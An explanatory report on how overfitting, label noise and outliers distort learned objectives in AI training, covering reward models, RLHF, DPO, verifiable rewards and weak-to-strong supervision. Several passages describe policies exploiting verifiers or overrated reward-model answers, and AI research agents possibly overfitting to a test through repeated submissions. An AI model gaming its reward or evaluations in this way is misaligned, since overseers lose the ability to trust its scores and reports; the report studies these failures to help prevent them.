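# Overfitting, outliers and robust statistics in training AI systems to do what their designers intend

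## What are overfitting and outliers, and how do they reach a system's objective?

A model overfits when it fits accidental features of its training sample and so does worse on new data than on that sample. An outlier is a data point far from what most of the data would suggest, and a few outliers can pull a fitted model well away from the pattern in the rest. Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that looks for methods whose results don't change much because of a few outliers.

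Statisticians encountered overfitting and outliers when making predictions. Both also matter in AI design because developers can seldom write down what they want a language model to do. Instead, they collect examples of good answers, comparisons between answers, or automatically graded attempts, and the model learns its objective from this sample. Faults in the sample can therefore distort the objective.

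### Error on the sample and error on new data

Suppose a model f predicts a quantity y from an input x, and a loss function L puts a number on each mistake, for instance the squared difference between prediction and truth. The training error is the average loss over the n examples in the sample:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Practitioners care about R(f), the average loss over the whole population from which the examples came. The difference between R(f) and the training error is the generalisation gap. Practitioners can't compute R(f) directly because they don't know the population distribution, so they set some data aside and measure the error on that. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn that this test error is only an estimate. Noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test set and a change in the distribution can all make it unreliable.

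A low training error does not by itself show that a model is useful. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, gives the extreme case of a model that stores every training example and looks up the answer. This model has the lowest possible training error but no practical value.

*Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, a page in the documentation of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits polynomials of degree 1, 4 and 15 to 30 points from part of a cosine curve, with added random noise of standard deviation 0.1. It fits each polynomial to 27 of the points, measures the squared error on the other three, and repeats this until every point has been held out once. The degree-1 polynomial has an average error of 0.408 because a straight line can't follow the curve, which is called underfitting. The degree-4 polynomial averages 0.043, not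 far above the 0.01 that the noise alone would cause. The degree-15 polynomial overfits, and its error averages about 182 million.

With 16 coefficients for 27 points, the last curve is flexible enough to fit the noise. It fits the training points at least as well as the other two curves do, since a higher-degree polynomial can always reproduce a lower-degree one. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which training error keeps falling as the model grows more complex, but error on new data begins to rise beyond some point.

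The mean of 182 million comes almost entirely from one of the ten rounds. The standard deviation across the rounds is 546 million, three times the mean, and ten non-negative numbers can have that ratio only if one of them supplies practically the whole total. In that round the curve missed by roughly 43,000, on a function that stays between −1 and 1. The script sorts the points first, so each round removes three neighbouring points. The round with the huge error probably removed one end of the range, so the overfitted curve had to extrapolate beyond the remaining data.

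Bandeira and colleagues split the expected squared error of a prediction into squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. Bias is systematic error, and variance measures how much the fit would change with a different random sample. Overfitting shows up as large variance. The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme parameter values to the loss. This makes the fit slightly biased but much less sensitive to the sample.

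### Outliers and contamination

Outliers distort a fit through the loss function. Bandeira and colleagues point out that under squared error, a single observation with a large error can dominate the fit. If nine points miss the curve by 1 and a tenth misses it by 10, the tenth contributes 100 of the 109 units of loss, and the fitting procedure will bend the curve a long way to reduce that error. Under absolute error, the same point contributes 10 of 19 units.

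An outlier may be wrong or merely rare. A temperature of 45 degrees in a northern city could come from a broken thermometer or a record heatwave, and one can't tell which from its distance from the other readings. Contamination is a separate idea that concerns where a data point came from. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the data that comes from something other than the process one wants to learn. Contaminated points can look ordinary. For example, an annotator comparing two nearly equal answers may click the wrong button, which produces a wrong label that is hard to spot.

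### What more data cures

A learned objective can differ from the intended one because of sampling error, contamination or misspecification. More data of the same kind corrects only sampling error.

Sampling error comes from having too few examples, so that chance features of the sample look like part of the pattern. It is the main source of overfitting, and it shrinks as the sample grows. More data does not shrink the error caused by contamination. If one thermometer in ten reads 20 degrees too high, the average is 2 degrees too high with either a hundred readings or a million, although the larger sample makes the wrong average look more certain.

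Misspecification means that the model cannot express what it should learn, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Bandeira and colleagues call this a design-time issue, because even with infinite data the best model in the class misses the true relationship. A simple example for objectives is a scoring system that must give each answer the same score for every user. If half the users want short answers and half want thorough ones, no single score is right for both groups, however many users one asks.

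### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers start from a pretrained model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. They then adapt it in stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a text was in a model's training data, follows a published recipe whose three stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

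In supervised fine-tuning, developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by giving them a high probability. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A token with probability one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token with probability one in a million has a loss of 13.8, so outliers such as strange or mistaken demonstrations affect the objective far more than ordinary ones. Overfitting occurs when the model memorises the particular demonstrations, including their accidents of style. The collections can be large (the one for the OLMo 2 language models has about 939,000 prompts), but they cover many tasks, so any one kind of request may have few examples.

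Imitation also has limits even when the data contain no errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

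P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Scores of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, so comparisons can show the difference between two scores but not their absolute level.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. If A is the answer labelled better and B is the other, the loss on the pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function.

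A network can easily overfit when each pair has only one label. Suppose 60% of people would prefer A, so the correct gap is about 0.41, but the data contain only one person's label, and that person chose A. The loss on that pair keeps falling however large the gap grows. A network with enough parameters to treat each pair separately can keep widening the gap for as long as training lasts, until it predicts A with near certainty, even though only a mild majority prefers it. If the label had come from one of the other 40%, the network would have predicted B just as confidently.

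When a model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label has a stronger effect than a correct one. The loss pushes the gap in the direction of the label with a force of 1 − σ(gap). At a margin of 2, a correct label exerts a force of 0.12, while a swapped label exerts 0.88 in the opposite direction, more than seven times as much. At a margin of 5, the ratio is nearly 150. The most influential labeling mistakes are therefore on pairs that the model would otherwise rank correctly by a wide margin.

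Contamination also causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. If annotators swap a random tenth of the labels, a pair with a true preference probability of 0.88 has a probability of about 0.80 in the data, and a reward model trained on unlimited data would learn a reward gap of 1.42 instead of the true gap of 2.

The Bradley-Terry form is also misspecified, because it assumes that everybody shares one score. It also rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that multiply the gap between scores by a reliability number for each annotator, which is close to zero for someone who answers at random. They add that one number per person may still be too crude, because an annotator can be reliable on some prompts and careless on others.

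### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Once there is a reward model, the developers can train the language model to score well on it. In this setting the language model is the policy, seen as a probability distribution π over answers. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, as opposed to the true utility, which is what the designers want and cannot measure directly. The training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), samples answers from the policy, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is:

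maximise (average reward of answers from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, making an answer a hundred times as likely as it was under the reference policy reduces the reward for that answer by 0.46.

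This KL penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as regularisation, the same technique that reduces overfitting when fitting a curve.

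How much protection it gives depends on β. The policy that maximises the objective has an exact form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Because the reward is in an exponent, overrating an answer by one unit when β = 0.1 multiplies its weight by e^10, about 22,000. All the reward model's errors, whether from overfitting or bad labels, affect the policy through this exponential. Raising β reduces their effect, but also the effect of whatever the reward model has got right.

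### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the formula for the best policy backwards. If π is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), then r equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two answers to one prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

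This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the policy's own log-ratios as the reward, and needs no separate reward model or sampling during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) classes DPO as a direct alignment algorithm, within the wider family of preference fine-tuning methods that also includes RLHF.

DPO has no separate reward model, so any overfitting to the preference pairs happens in the policy itself. The effect of wrong labels also changes during training, because the gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by how strongly the policy's ordering disagrees with the label. At the start π equals π₀, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. As the policy learns to order most pairs as their labels say, the weight on those pairs falls, and the pairs it still orders against their labels count for relatively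 more. Some of these are hard cases the policy can still learn from. Others have wrong labels, and the loss treats the policy's correct ordering of them as an error. Rafailov and colleagues tried removing the weights and found that the language model could then degenerate.

### Automatic graders

For tasks where a program can check the answer, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with that program. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes how this is typically done, by testing symbolic equivalence in mathematics and running test programs in coding. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The objective, as given in *DéjàQ* (2026), has the same KL penalty as before.

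RLVR is attractive because it gives cleaner data. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers chose it because every prompt in their training set could be checked unambiguously, which let them avoid a reward model whose noise could have dominated the gradient. If the check is correct, this solves the problem of noisy human labels, but the objective can still be misspecified, since code can pass the tests without being good code. Liu and colleagues also note that verifiable rewards leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

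When a grader scores a model's attempts, the grader's errors play the same role as wrong labels. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at each problem and scores each one relative to the others. The simplest version subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in eight passes, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.125, so the passing attempt gets a weight of +0.875 in training and each failing one gets −0.125. Genuine passes are rare on hard problems, so a single false pass can get the largest weight in its group. Overfitting here means learning the particular problems, or the grader's habits, instead of the skill.

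Training curves alone will not reveal whether a model is exploiting its verifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter model in which the overall reward rose steadily while the KL divergence from the reference policy gradually grew. The report interprets these trends as a sign of better answers. That may well be right, but the reward comes from the same verifiers whose scores the model was trained to maximise, so it would also rise if the model were exploiting them.

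The stages also build on one another. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* notes that the Olmo model it studies went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in turn, and that it can be hard to tell from the finished model what happened at each stage. A fault learned in an early stage becomes part of the reference policy for the next, and the KL penalty then discourages the model from moving away from it.

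### Errors in a predictor and errors in an objective

R(f) is an average over the inputs a model ordinarily receives. This is a sensible way to measure a predictor, because a model of house prices that is very wrong about one house in a thousand is still useful. A reward model is first trained to predict human choices, and developers can test it in the same way, on held-out preference pairs. When they then use it as an objective, the inputs are no longer ordinary, because the policy shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

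Suppose a prompt has a thousand possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy. Of these, 999 have a true utility of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The last is worthless, with a true utility of 0, but the reward model gives it 11. The average error over the thousand answers is only 0.011, and checking one answer at random would find the error one time in a thousand. Yet under the formula for the best policy with β = 1, the worthless answer gets 96% of the probability, and the average true utility drops from 0.999 to 0.04. With β = 3, the worthless answer would get under 3%. A high enough penalty can therefore contain an error of this size, but the right setting depends on the size of an error that nobody has seen.

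Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its data and still lead to a bad policy. Optimisation concentrates on the answers that the model overrates, even if these were rare or absent when the annotators gave their labels, so the model's errors are not averaged over typical inputs as they would be if it were used only for prediction.

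## When does memorising wrong labels do harm?

Experiments have shown that a neural network can memorise every wrong label in its training set and still do fairly well on new data. The bias-variance trade-off suggests that a model should never fit noisy data perfectly, and textbooks had often used such a fit to illustrate overfitting. The harm these labels do depends on how far their effect spreads to other inputs, and on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

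### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a class drawn at random, so that the labels had no relation to the photographs. They then trained standard image networks without changing any settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network scored 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. Fitting the random labels took at most a few times longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

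Classical theory attributes a small generalisation gap to the model's limited flexibility. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment rules this out, because effectively simple networks would have failed to fit random labels. Regularisation doesn't explain the good test results either, since adding two common forms (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights) raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

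Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the wrong labels did harm, but a network that had memorised them could still use the pattern in the correct ones.

### Double descent

Linear regression shows how a perfect fit can be disastrous in one model and nearly harmless in a larger one. Take n examples, each with p independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, and let v be the variance of the noise in the labels. Fit them by least squares, and where several solutions fit perfectly, choose the one with the smallest coefficients (the smallest sum of squares). The noise then adds this much to the expected squared error on new data:

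v · p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and v · n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

With 100 examples, the noise adds about 1v to the error at 50 inputs, 10v at 90 and 98v at 98. Beyond 100 inputs the added error falls, from 100v at 102 inputs to about 1v at 200 and 0.01v at 10,000. In this pattern, called double descent, error first falls as the model grows and picks up more of the signal, climbs to a peak where the model can only just fit the data, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues described the pattern in 2018, and Nakkiran and colleagues reported it in deep networks a year later.

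At the peak, essentially one set of coefficients fits the data, and those coefficients may have to be enormous to reproduce the noise. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, including some with small coefficients. Gradient descent tends to find one of these small-coefficient fits, and always does in linear models whose coefficients start at zero.

More data normally reduces sampling error, but near the peak it can increase the error. With 100 inputs, going from 50 examples to 98 raises the error caused by noise from about 1v to 98v. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) calls this sample-wise double descent.

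But the formula leaves out the signal. With 10,000 equally important inputs and only 100 examples, the smallest-coefficient solution would miss about 99% of the signal. A model that fits its training data perfectly can predict well only if it has a few important directions for the signal and many unimportant ones for the noise.

### How noise can hide

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this happens. To see the mechanism in a simple case, suppose there are 100 training examples, whose inputs vary in 5 strong directions, each with variance 1, and 10,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.0005. The true relationship depends only on the strong directions.

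The 5 strong directions can't reproduce 100 noisy labels, so the fit must use the weak directions for the remainder. Each example's weak part has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5. If a label is wrong by e, the fit can match it by adding e/5 times that example's weak part to the coefficients. This adjustment changes the prediction by e on that example but by only about 0.01e on a new one, because two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. The 100 adjustments have random signs and partly cancel, so together they add a squared error of 100 × 0.01² × v, or 0.01v. Estimating the 5 strong coefficients from 100 noisy examples adds another 0.05v, as in ordinary regression.

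The general result uses λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the variances of the inputs along their main directions, from largest to smallest. It measures the number of weak directions by an effective rank. If the first k directions are strong, then

R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

When the weak directions all have the same variance, R is simply their number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error above the best possible is at most

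c · ‖θ‖² · λ₁ · max{ √(r/n), r/n, √(log(1/δ)/n) } + c · log(1/δ) · v · (k/n + n/R)

Here θ is the vector of true coefficients, r is the sum of all the variances divided by the largest, and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Strictly, v in this bound is a limit on how widely the noise can spread. The first term covers distortion of the signal and the second covers noise. In the example, r is 10, so √(r/n) is 0.32. This limit is loose, since the distortion actually shrinks the strong coefficients by about 5%. In the second term, k/n is 5/100 and n/R is 100/10,000, which gives the 0.05 and 0.01 found above. Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same k/n + n/R, so a perfect fit can be harmless only if there are many more weak directions than examples.

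This theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero for every input. The model can store annotators' random mistakes in the weak directions. But if annotators consistently prefer longer answers, that preference becomes part of the θ that the model is estimating, and the model stores it in the strong directions with the rest of θ.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that a classifier that fits its training labels perfectly always stores all the noise in them, even when the overfitting is benign. If a random tenth of two-class labels are wrong, this noise is about 0.47 bits per label. In the benign case, it doesn't affect predictions on fresh inputs, but it would affect predictions on the training inputs themselves. A policy searching for high scores from a reward model might find inputs where the model has stored such errors.

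### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, objected that most proofs of benign overfitting require more input dimensions than examples, whereas in practice the task stays the same while the data grow. They classified methods by what happens to the test error in that case.

| Regime | Test error as the data grow | Examples |
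|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible | Networks stopped early; kernel regression with a penalty |
| Tempered | Settles at a level above the lowest | Networks trained to a perfect fit; copying the nearest neighbour's label |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or matches guessing in classification | Regression at the double-descent peak; Gaussian kernel regression without a penalty |

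Kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training points, can fall into any of the three. If the kernel's eigenvalues, which correspond to the variances λ above, fall off like 1/i^α, a perfect fit ends up with a test error of α · v, where the minimum is v. The Laplace kernel, a common choice, has α = 1 + 1/d in d dimensions, so memorising the noise raises test error above the minimum by 100% in one dimension but only 10% in ten.

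For deep networks, Mallinar and colleagues relied on experiments. They trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipped some of the training labels, and measured errors against clean test labels. The errors persisted as the training set grew. Across their classification tasks, the test error approached the fraction of labels flipped, so flipping 10% of the labels eventually led to about 10% wrong answers. Copying the label of the nearest training example would produce the same error rate. A network trained to a perfect fit thus seems to reproduce random label errors at about the rate they occur in the training data, although the datasets were of moderate size and the experiments did not include language models.

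### Clean patterns first

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that they learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual examples. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) attributes this to the fact that correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at the start of training.

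For instance, suppose 100 similar photographs show cats, but 10 of them are labelled "dog". Under the logistic loss, each label initially pulls with a force of 0.5, so the features that all the photographs share get a net pull of 40 towards "cat". As with preference pairs, the balance then shifts towards the wrong labels, until the forces cancel when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Up to this point, the network answers "cat" for the mislabelled photographs too. Memorisation then begins, because the network can reduce the loss further only by using details that distinguish those 10 photographs from the rest.

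According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for noisy labels use this order by treating examples with a consistently small loss as probably correct. But the argument depends on the mistakes being scattered. If all 10 mislabelled photographs showed black cats, the network could learn "black cats are dogs" as a simple pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorised human annotation errors on CIFAR images more easily than synthetic errors at the same rate. People tend to make mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images, so their mistakes have more in common. A correctly labelled example of something rare can also have a large loss, and these methods would discard it.

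### What early stopping gains

If a network learns the clean pattern before it memorises the wrong labels, a developer can stop training in between. Mallinar and colleagues trained a small network on a task where the correct answer was always 1 and the labels had noise of variance 1. The test error soon came close to the best possible, but it began to rise once the training error fell below 1, which requires fitting the noise. They also trained networks on images of the digits 0 and 1 with a sizable share of the labels flipped. As the amount of data grew, the test error approached zero for networks stopped at the best moment, but not for fully trained ones.

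Recognising "the best moment" usually requires a validation set. Random mistakes in the validation labels matter little. If a share ε of two-class labels has been flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a. With ε = 0.1, true accuracies of 95% and 90% appear as 86% and 82%, so the better model still scores higher. Systematic mistakes matter more, because a model that has learned to copy them scores higher on validation labels that also contain them.

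### Strong models with weak supervisors

Human supervisors make both kinds of mistake, and they may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this situation at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The student could either learn the intended task, which it might already largely understand from pretraining, or learn to predict the small model's labels.

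Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

The students were models from the GPT-4 family, and they beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst on the task closest to this report's subject, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

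The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. When they were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy on the preference task often rose and then dropped well before they had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on this task and 15 on the language tasks. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop captured only about a third of the gain on the language tasks, as one would expect if the supervisors' mistakes were systematic.

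Burns and colleagues call this overfitting to the weak labels. In this report's terms it is mostly contamination, because fresh labels from the same supervisor would contain the same kinds of mistakes. Burns and colleagues also point out that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

To reduce the copying, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. In its simplest form, the term replaces the weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", which counts as a probability of 1. With equal weights, the new target for "yes" is 0.65. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25%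 to nearly 80%. The term can help only where the student's first inclination is right, and no method they tried worked in every setting.

These results may not carry over to human supervision, for two reasons. The pretraining text contained human-level work on these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. It also contained far more human errors than small-model errors, so human mistakes may be easier for a language model to imitate.

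### Later tests and theory

EleutherAI's *weak to strong* repeated the experiment with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to improve the result failed. One of these removed the 10% of examples whose labels disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal representations. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant.

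Filtering has another drawback in mathematics. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that removing wrongly labelled problems can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does badly on hard ones. Their method improves both the labels and the questions, and on some models it recovered the whole gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently gave the problem to a team of AI agents. On chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the gain may come from overfitting to the test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but a second one failed on code. When the researchers tried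 another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise. Preference data therefore still look like a hard case outside the agents' setting.

Theoretical work has begun to explain how a strong model can outperform the weak model that labelled its training data. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed images with an easy clue and a hard one, such as a dog's face and its tail. The weak model can use only the face, so it guesses when just the tail is visible. It labels pictures with both correctly because of the face, and the strong model can learn from those labels that the tail also means "dog". The strong model can then correct the weak model's guesses. When data is scarce, whether fitting every label is benign or harmful depends on the number of examples. When data is abundant, the strong model corrects the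 labels early in training, but in their experiments it fell back to roughly the weak model's error rate when they trained it until it fitted every label.

More labels can have the same effect as more training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proved for linear regression that a fully trained student beats its teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in a middle range. The student learns too little of the signal if it has too few examples, and reproduces the teacher's noise if it has too many.

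The type of error also matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when a teacher's error comes mainly from variance, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as the data grow. When the error is mainly bias, improvement is possible only under further conditions. A designer can't easily tell which errors a student will inherit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that agreement between student and supervisor on unlabelled data is not enough to identify how useful the supervisor is, so the designer eventually needs labels from a more reliable source.

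### One pass or several

Developers usually go through most of their pretraining text about once. During a single pass, the model predicts each passage before it trains on it, so apart from duplicates, the training loss also measures error on new data. The model has little opportunity to memorise isolated mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' network began to fit random labels only after several passes through the training set. Mallinar and colleagues found that a network trained for one pass on noisy images of handwritten digits was benign, while the same architecture trained to a perfect fit was tempered.

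Post-training sets are much smaller, and developers often train on them more than once. With each pass, the model can fit more of the quirks of particular demonstrations, or widen the reward gap on a preference pair that only one person has labelled. Limiting training to a single pass protects much less against systematic mistakes, because every new example can repeat them. In the OpenAI experiments, the students started copying their supervisors' mistakes during the first pass.

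A second pass over good data can still be worthwhile. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked reasoning. At a low learning rate, a second pass raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 28.7% to 39.0%, while its score on a science test slipped from 41.8% to 40.1%. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 40.5% in the first pass and hardly changed in the second. A single pass at five times the learning rate gave better scores on mathematics (44.3%) and instructions (54.3%) than two passes at the low rate, so the number of passes alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned or forgotten.

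## How does a reward model overfit, and what does optimising against it do?

Developers often train a reward model for only one pass over its preference pairs, because its loss on held-out pairs tends to rise after that. Even one pass can cause overfitting if the same answers recur in many pairs. Optimising a policy against the reward model then makes the reward model's errors more harmful, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

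### Correlated comparisons

OpenAI had this problem with InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over it.

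When one person ranks nine answers, the ranking gives 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Shuffling spreads those eight pairs through training, so the network can update on the same answer eight times in nominally one pass. The 36 pairs also contain much less information than 36 separate judgements, because they all come from one ranking.

OpenAI stopped the reward model from overfitting by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. Validation accuracy improved, and training took less compute because the network processed each answer only once. Lambert points out that the averaging also keeps prompts with many answers from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

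A reward model could also overfit to the people who labelled its data. To test this, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers in the fifth with 69.6%. The gap is small, and the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

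### Answers that few people have compared

Preference data contain many comparisons of some kinds of answer and very few of others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a rarely compared answer can receive the highest score. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first answer and the second, but only one between the first and the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller in that one comparison prefers the third answer with probability 0.27. If the labeller does prefer it, the third answer's score can rise without limit because of that single label. A policy trained on these scores will choose the third answer, whose true reward is 0, over the first, which has won about 731 comparisons.

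More data doesn't help if a rare comparison becomes rarer as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three possible answers in which the fitted policy picks a worthless answer with probability at least 0.09.

Stopping early works because, if all scores start out equal, a single gradient step gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first answer has about 461 more wins than losses and the third has only one more, so the first stays ahead. But this rule favours answers that appear often. An answer that won 60 of 100 comparisons (a net total of 20) would score higher than one that won 10 out of 10 (a net total of 10).

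The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass, it replaces every label y with

(1 − b) · y + b · (the model's predicted probability)

If the label is 1, the model predicts 0.6 and b, the weight on the prediction, is 0.7, the new label is 0.72. The loss is then lowest at a reward gap of 0.94 instead of infinity. For pairs with many comparisons, the model learns the right gap before the labels have moved far. Rare pairs hardly affect the model, so their labels drift towards one half and their reward gap stays near zero.

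In experiments with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, ordinary training overfitted after one or two passes through the data, while the test loss with smoothing kept falling. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models began to get worse after a few thousand steps, but those trained on the smoothed ones kept improving. Training with smoothing still has to be stopped in time, because in the equations Zhu and colleagues use to analyse the method, the only state in which nothing changes is one where the model has no preferences at all. In their experiments, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They acknowledge that their account covers only random variation in the labels, and that bias may contribute to the problem.

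### Selection error

Even a reward model with no systematic bias will usually overrate the answer it scores highest, an effect decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a prompt, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model adds to each value an independent error from the same distribution, so the scores have a variance of 2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the top score is error, and the true value of that answer is only about 2.3.

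If the errors have variance v, the winner's apparent value is 3.24 · √(1 + v) and its true value is 3.24/√(1 + v). A noisier reward model therefore produces a higher score but a worse answer. With v = 4, for example, the apparent value is 7.2 and the true value is 1.4.

Models overfit because fitting means selecting, from many candidates, one that scores well on a finite sample, and part of that score is luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

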